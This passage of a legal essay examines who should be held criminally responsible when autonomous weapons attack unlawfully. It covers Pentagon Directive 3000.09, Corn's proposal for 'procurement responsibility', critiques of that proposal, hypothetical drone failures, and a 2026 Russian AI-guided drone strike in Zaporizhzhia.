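If testing before fielding leaves such gaps, one remedy is to keep a person involved until the weapon fires, which supporters call meaningful human control. In a demanding version, an operator must be able to intervene in the targeting decision during an attack. The practical argument for this is that an operator may notice something the testers never imagined, such as a wedding party on a road that the weapon has learned to treat as a supply route.

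Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, defend the same requirement even for a machine that obeys the law better than soldiers do. They start from the fact that the law permits a soldier to kill enemy fighters but doesn't oblige him to. They recall George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which a half-dressed enemy ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. A machine that attacks every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect the freedom not to pull the trigger, for whatever reason, which they regard as part of human dignity. They don't rest their case on compassion alone, since they accept that soldiers' anger and cruelty also lead to crimes.

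Corn's proposals don't answer this argument. The machine he wants could offer an enemy the chance to surrender, but Orwell's man wasn't surrendering, and no commander would have written a rule to spare a man for holding up his trousers. The difficulty for Shany and Shereshevsky is that if a machine killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, keeping soldiers in its place would mean more civilian deaths for the sake of an occasional act of mercy towards an enemy. They say their argument means that such weapons would need better results to be justified, but this leaves open how much better.

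Human control is also of little use if the person has no time to exercise it. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to check a target from a list of 37,000. An operator in that position could refuse to approve an attack, but would rarely notice a reason to.

Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the debate pays too much attention to these last moments. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), he argues that obedience to the law depends on the people, machines and rules involved throughout a weapon's life, from the first plans to reviews after use. His example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew made the decision, so a person was in control, but their interface had design faults that the Navy had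 failed to correct after they were discovered.

The case supports Corn's view that decisions made long before an attack can determine its outcome. It also exposes a weakness in his three steps: they all come before the weapon is fielded. Regan's list continues through training, command and use, and ends with a review of what the weapon did, which would show an army what its tests had missed.

Corn would address doubts about a machine's judgment by restricting where commanders may use it, as with the Phalanx. A weapon approved only for areas with few or no civilians needs far less ability to judge proportionality than one approved for a city. Restrictions also make testing more convincing, because a weapon that hunts tanks in an empty desert will encounter fewer situations that the tests didn't cover than one that patrols a town. But they don't protect an enemy who is trying to surrender there.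 An area that was empty when the official approved the weapon may also be full of refugees on the day of the attack, so somebody has to check shortly before launch and, ideally, be able to call the weapon back.

### The Pentagon's directive

Corn presents Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of standards like his. As he summarises it, the directive requires any autonomous weapon to "be capable of exercising judgment analogous to that of a human" when an attack raises questions of distinction or proportionality. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the version he cites, instead requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which means judgment by people rather than by the weapon.

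Other parts of Corn's summary are closer to the directive. He says it calls for fail-safes and a chance for people to intervene before a malfunction does unacceptable damage. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that can't finish an attack in the time its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for further input. The text also requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries", a search for unexpected behaviour in complex surroundings, and new tests after any change to the software. These rules address software updates and cunning enemies better than Corn's chapter does.

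The directive is less strict than Corn on exceptions. Under the 2012 text, three senior officials had to approve most lethal autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles under human supervision, without selecting people as targets, were exempt. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive all the approval requirements except the legal review. Corn's standards allow no such waiver, which an army would be most tempted to use when it had an urgent need in wartime.

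The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) keeps the rule requiring "appropriate" human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clarify the rule. One officer could take "appropriate" to mean that a person must approve each target, and another that a person need only decide to launch a drone into an area. The revision also requires testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, whereas the 2012 version said they would "ensure" that it worked as intended. The new wording is closer to Corn's idea because it no longer implies that tests can guarantee the result, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

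Covered weapons still need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon at both stages, along with the head of research at the first and the head of acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can still waive this review for urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

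The June 2026 memorandum's deadline for updating the 2023 directive passed in early September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 directive is apparently still in force. The memorandum also requires a review every year, as CSIS notes. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, worried that a rushed revision would cut testing short. Coons and Reed's (2026) *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would write requirements for review and verification into statute. Because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not an act of Congress, this would bring the United States closer to the national standards Corn wants.

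Any testing rule needs people to carry it out, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half. The 2012 directive had made that office responsible for judging whether the weapons under its oversight had been through enough realistic testing. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025, and that Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and performance for Congress. The auditors found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70 per cent understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible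 AI unfinished.

These offices have many other duties, and the figures don't prove that the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon without proper tests. But Corn's scheme needs lawyers with time to study each weapon's AI and testers who can run thousands of realistic trials and repeat them when the software changes. The Pentagon has been cutting the staff for this work while pressing to field AI faster.

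## Who should answer when an autonomous weapon attacks unlawfully

If an army rushes its tests of an autonomous weapon and the weapon then kills people who should have been spared, prosecutors have to decide whether anyone committed a crime. They would normally look first at the field commander who chose to use the weapon. Corn would have them look at the official who approved it for use, because the fault was already in the machine when the commander received it.

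### How procurement responsibility would work

According to Corn, command responsibility makes sense for soldiers because it pushes commanders to train and discipline them. He says in a footnote that this kind of liability presupposes that the commander could have influenced his subordinate enough to prevent the crime. A field commander has no such influence over a truly autonomous weapon, so threatening him with prison would not make the weapon less likely to attack unlawfully.

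Corn would extend command responsibility to the official who approves an autonomous weapon, because that official could have insisted on better tests or refused to sign. Corn calls this procurement responsibility. A prosecutor would have to prove that the weapon violated the law of armed conflict and that the approval process was "objectively insufficient" to ensure compliance. The official would answer only for objectively foreseeable failures, but could not pass the blame to the engineer who ran the tests or the lawyer who wrote the opinion, because Corn wants the decision-maker to be personally satisfied that the weapon works. He expects officials who know this to demand stronger evidence.

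Corn also draws on the rules about who may fight. Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to have a disciplinary system and a command responsible for its subordinates' conduct. A civilian who supports an army in the field is entitled to prisoner-of-war status if captured, but has no right to take part in the fighting. Corn argues that this is because the civilian is not under military command, since a civilian could easily carry a weapon openly, wear a badge and obey the law. In Corn's view, the law allows only people under a responsible superior's control to make combat decisions. When software makes those decisions, somebody must have equivalent responsibility for the software. This is a good reason to make someone answerable, but it doesn't show that the penalty should be criminal. A government could also dismiss the official or compensate the victims.

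Corn admits that existing law does not support his proposal. Approving officials are rarely commanders, and command responsibility requires even civilian superiors to have had authority over the people who committed the crimes. He writes that the doctrine's foundation "will not support the weight" of the change. No prosecutor could charge anyone with procurement responsibility today, because it would require new law.

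### What the field commander still answers for

Corn is inconsistent about how much responsibility shifts away from the field commander. He writes in one sentence that the focus "must shift" away from the commander, and in another that the doctrine should apply to officials "and not only to fielding commanders". The second version fits the rest of the chapter better. A commander who uses any weapon intending to break the law remains personally guilty, and Corn expects commanders to keep autonomous weapons within their approved uses.

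The commander still decides whether to attack. In a 2012 Brooklyn Law Review article, Corn asked how much information a commander needs before treating a person or building as a lawful target. The law requires a reasonable judgment but doesn't specify how much evidence that takes. Corn drew on American search law, under which a police officer needs less evidence to stop someone briefly than to arrest them. He proposed that the law of targeting likewise require an amount of information that varies with the situation. In 2015 he argued in the Pepperdine Law Review that a careful process for planning attacks deserves more credit as a protection for civilians. He has since applied the same approach to Israeli operations in Gaza, objecting to critics who infer a crime from the number of dead without asking what the commander knew.

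The test applies easily to autonomous weapons, though neither article is about them. Before launching one, a reasonable commander would find out what its approval covers, who is likely to be in the area, and whether the weapon has made mistakes before. He can't inspect the software himself, but he can rely on the approval, much as he relies on a radar picture, until he has reason to doubt it.

### One weapon, three failures

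Suppose an army approves a drone that searches an area for up to an hour and attacks any armoured vehicle it finds. The approval allows its use only in open country, at least five kilometres from a town.

A major sees enemy tanks passing through a town and launches the drone there, and it destroys a bus. The major is mainly responsible because he ignored a limit that existed to prevent this. Whether he is guilty of a war crime depends on what he knew. Heller notes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. If nobody had told the major about the limit, investigators would turn to his superiors. The official who approved the weapon has done nothing wrong, as long as he stated the limit clearly.

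Now suppose the major keeps to the limits. The army planned to use the drone all year, but its testers flew it only in summer. In January the drone mistakes a snow-covered tractor for an armoured vehicle and kills the family riding on it. The major had no warning of the fault. Corn would hold the official who approved the drone responsible, because anyone planning for winter should have thought of snow. Under existing law that official would probably escape liability unless he knew of the problem. Heller describes a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones. Its programmer knows of the weakness, but the officer who activates it does not. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. Procurement responsibility would matter most when nobody knew of the fault because nobody had looked for it.

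Finally, suppose the army tested the drone thoroughly, in snow, rain and darkness, and outside experts found no serious fault. One evening it attacks an ambulance on an empty road because of a combination of low sun, wet paint and slight sensor damage that no competent tester would have thought to try. The major and the official acted reasonably, and nobody is criminally liable under existing law or Corn's proposal. The state may still be responsible. Ford explains in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* that a state answers for a breach of its international obligations if the law attributes the conduct to it.

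Many real failures would fall between the tractor and the ambulance and be hard to classify. An official who approves a drone after 3,000 clean trials knows it will probably make a mistake eventually, and Heller writes of the "predictable unpredictability" of autonomous weapons. If this general knowledge made every mistake foreseeable, an official would become a criminal whenever his weapon failed, and few sensible people would take the job. But existing case law requires more. Ford cites the appeal judges in the Yugoslav tribunal's Blaškić case, who held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough for criminal responsibility. A court would have to ask whether reasonable tests would have revealed the particular fault, which is difficult to judge fairly afterwards, when the fault looks obvious. The national standards Corn wants would help, because judges could compare the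 tests with what the standards required at the time.

### Has the commander really lost control?

Corn's proposal depends on the claim that the field commander has almost no influence over the weapon. Anderson thought the scheme suited machines far more advanced than those in prospect, but he broadly agreed that legal confidence in a weapon depends on a chain of responsibility from procurement to the commander in the field. He also pointed out that commanders constantly rely on information they can't check, which creates a difficulty for Corn. If a faulty radar leads a crew to shoot down an airliner, the official who approved the radar may have made the decisive mistake. Corn would need to explain why the buyer of an autonomous weapon should be criminally liable but the buyer of the radar should not. He could answer that the radar leaves the crew a chance to notice the error, though that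 chance may be small if they have only seconds to decide.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, an Army lawyer who draws on a textbook Corn co-wrote, offers a more complete alternative. He starts from the fact that even with human soldiers, commanders control the operation rather than every shot. He therefore defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to command responsibly. The commander must understand what the weapon can and can't do, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected.

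Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and is slightly worse than a person at telling them from civilian vehicles. Its commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. She could send piloted helicopters to the towns instead. If she needed the weapon nearer to civilians, she could mark hospitals and crowded districts as places it must not attack, or have a person supervise it. A commander who failed to take such reasonable measures could be criminally liable under the existing doctrine.

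This answer is convincing for the weapons armies have now. The commander of a tank-hunting drone determines most of what it might hit, so moving the blame to an official would excuse her too easily. The answer is less convincing for the machine Corn has in mind, because limits on time and place don't protect a wounded enemy whom the weapon fails to recognise as wounded, and a commander can't use a roadblock to protect soldiers who surrender.

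Miller accepts that a commander is not liable for a truly unforeseeable failure, which he compares to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. But he argues that this can happen only once, because the commander then has a duty to have the failure investigated. She may be liable if she keeps using the weapon without acting on what went wrong. If investigators can't work out why the software failed, he thinks she will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

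"Only once" is too optimistic. A drone that learned from examples might mistake a tractor for a tank in January and a greenhouse for a bunker in June, with no obvious connection between the two errors. The duty to investigate also doesn't protect the people killed by the first failure, whereas holding the official responsible, as Corn proposes, is meant to make that failure less likely. An army could adopt both approaches.

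### Convicting an official

Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special gap in accountability. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank is not guilty of a war crime, and neither is a pilot whose bombs drift into a village on an unexpected wind. In these cases, as with the unforeseeable drone failure, people die unlawfully or by accident and no individual is to blame. Heller argues that critics would have to show that machines make such mistakes more often than soldiers do. He also thinks that having many people work on an autonomous weapon helps prosecutors, since a court needs only one of them to have had the necessary knowledge.

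His comparison is a strong reply to those who want a ban because nobody could be held responsible, but a weaker one to Corn, who does not require somebody to be guilty after every death. Corn wants to give the official a reason to test properly. The case for that is stronger than the case for deterring a single soldier's mistake, because a bad approval can put the same fault into thousands of drones.

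Heller also makes the stronger objection that command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine can't commit one because it has no intent, so if the people who built and launched it are innocent, there is no crime for a superior to answer for. Even if legislators added approving officials to the list of superiors, the official in the snow case would go free, because neither the drone nor the major committed a crime. Legislators would need to create a separate offence, such as causing unlawful deaths by approving a weapon after an inadequate review. That offence would punish the official for his own carelessness, so it would be closer to manslaughter by gross negligence than to the doctrine Corn says he is extending.

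The offence would also have to specify how careless the official must be. Ford says that ordinary negligence is not enough for a war crime. Borrowing from the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, Ford looks for conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards". Heller thinks an honest mistake excuses a soldier even if it was grossly negligent. "Objectively insufficient" sounds less demanding than either standard. If it means that a competent reviewer would have ordered one more set of tests, the official could go to prison for a mistake that would not convict a soldier. Limiting the offence to gross failures, such as approving a winter weapon with no winter tests, would be easier to defend.

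Timing is another problem, because officials often approve weapons in peacetime, but a war crime requires an armed conflict. Ford reports that the scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack found no international case supporting a war-crimes conviction for something the accused did before the conflict began. They were writing about developers, but the same problem arises for officials who approve weapons. A new law could make officials responsible for keeping an inadequately tested weapon in service once war starts. That would also cover an official who inherited a bad decision.

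Causation becomes harder to prove as more time passes between a person's decision and the attack. Ford imagines that an operator activates a weapon in January and it shoots down a civilian aircraft in April, and asks whether the operator caused the deaths. An official may have approved the weapon years earlier, and engineers may have changed its software several times since.

Corn's proposal would apply to military and civilian officials alike, but the Rome Statute treats civilian superiors more leniently. Suppose the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved the drone without asking for winter tests. A military commander might be liable under the "should have known" standard, but the under secretary would probably not be liable under the civilian standard, which requires a superior to have disregarded information, because tests that were never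 run produced none. Even the vice chairman might not count as a commander, because American law bars him from commanding troops. Using the civilian standard for everyone would be simple, but it would protect officials who avoid asking awkward questions, which is the behaviour Corn wants to deter. A new offence would need one standard for everyone who approves a weapon.

American law would need more changes than most. In 2020 Corn and Rachel VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, argued in the American University Law Review that the United States should charge its own troops with war crimes by name, instead of relying on ordinary offences such as murder. They also wanted command responsibility added to the military's criminal code. The United States already applies that doctrine to enemy commanders tried by its military commissions, but an American officer who ignores his troops' crimes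 is more likely to face a charge such as dereliction of duty. The military code does not normally apply to civilian officials, so Congress would have to pass a separate law to cover an under secretary.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The New York Times reported the case on 24 August, citing Ukrainian officials and experts, and the other outlets rely on its report.

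Investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and several others believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The Insider reports that operators had first directed the drone towards a particular place. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the wreckage contained an Nvidia minicomputer and object-recognition software that was still readable because it was unencrypted. Nvidia is an unlikely defendant because it does not sell the computer in Russia, although Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that it is available through resellers.

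A prosecutor would first have to establish that the attack was unlawful. A petrol station can be a military target if it fuels army vehicles, and the prosecutor would then have to show that the expected harm to civilians was excessive. The drone also crashed before it reached its target, so the deaths may have resulted from a flying error, which human pilots also make, rather than a bad choice of target.

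If the attack was unlawful, the most obvious people to investigate are those who launched the drone. Anyone who sent it into a large city knowing that it could not tell civilian objects from military ones could be guilty under existing law, and Corn's proposal would not protect them. Investigators might also be able to use the readable software to find out who decided what the drone should look for. Heller argues that the people who set a weapon's targeting rules have themselves decided to kill, even though the machine picks the particular victim. If those rules told the drone to attack civilian petrol stations, a prosecutor would not need to rely on procurement responsibility.

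Corn's proposal would matter if the launch crew had good reason to believe that the drone worked. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the drone's AI system as experimental. An official who let troops use an unfinished system over a city would almost certainly fail Corn's test. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Russia must review new weapons, but the published accounts do not report who approved this one or how it was tested. Perhaps nobody formally approved it and a unit was trying it out. In that case, the officer who allowed the trial would have been both field commander and approving official, which Corn's division between the two does not cover.

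Identifying that person would not be enough to bring him to trial. The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Ukraine. In June 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's defence minister until the previous month, and General Valery Gerasimov. The warrants concern missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid and were issued partly because the two men allegedly failed to control their forces. A civilian minister can therefore face charges in The Hague for what his forces do, but Russia does not recognise the court and has refused to hand either man over.
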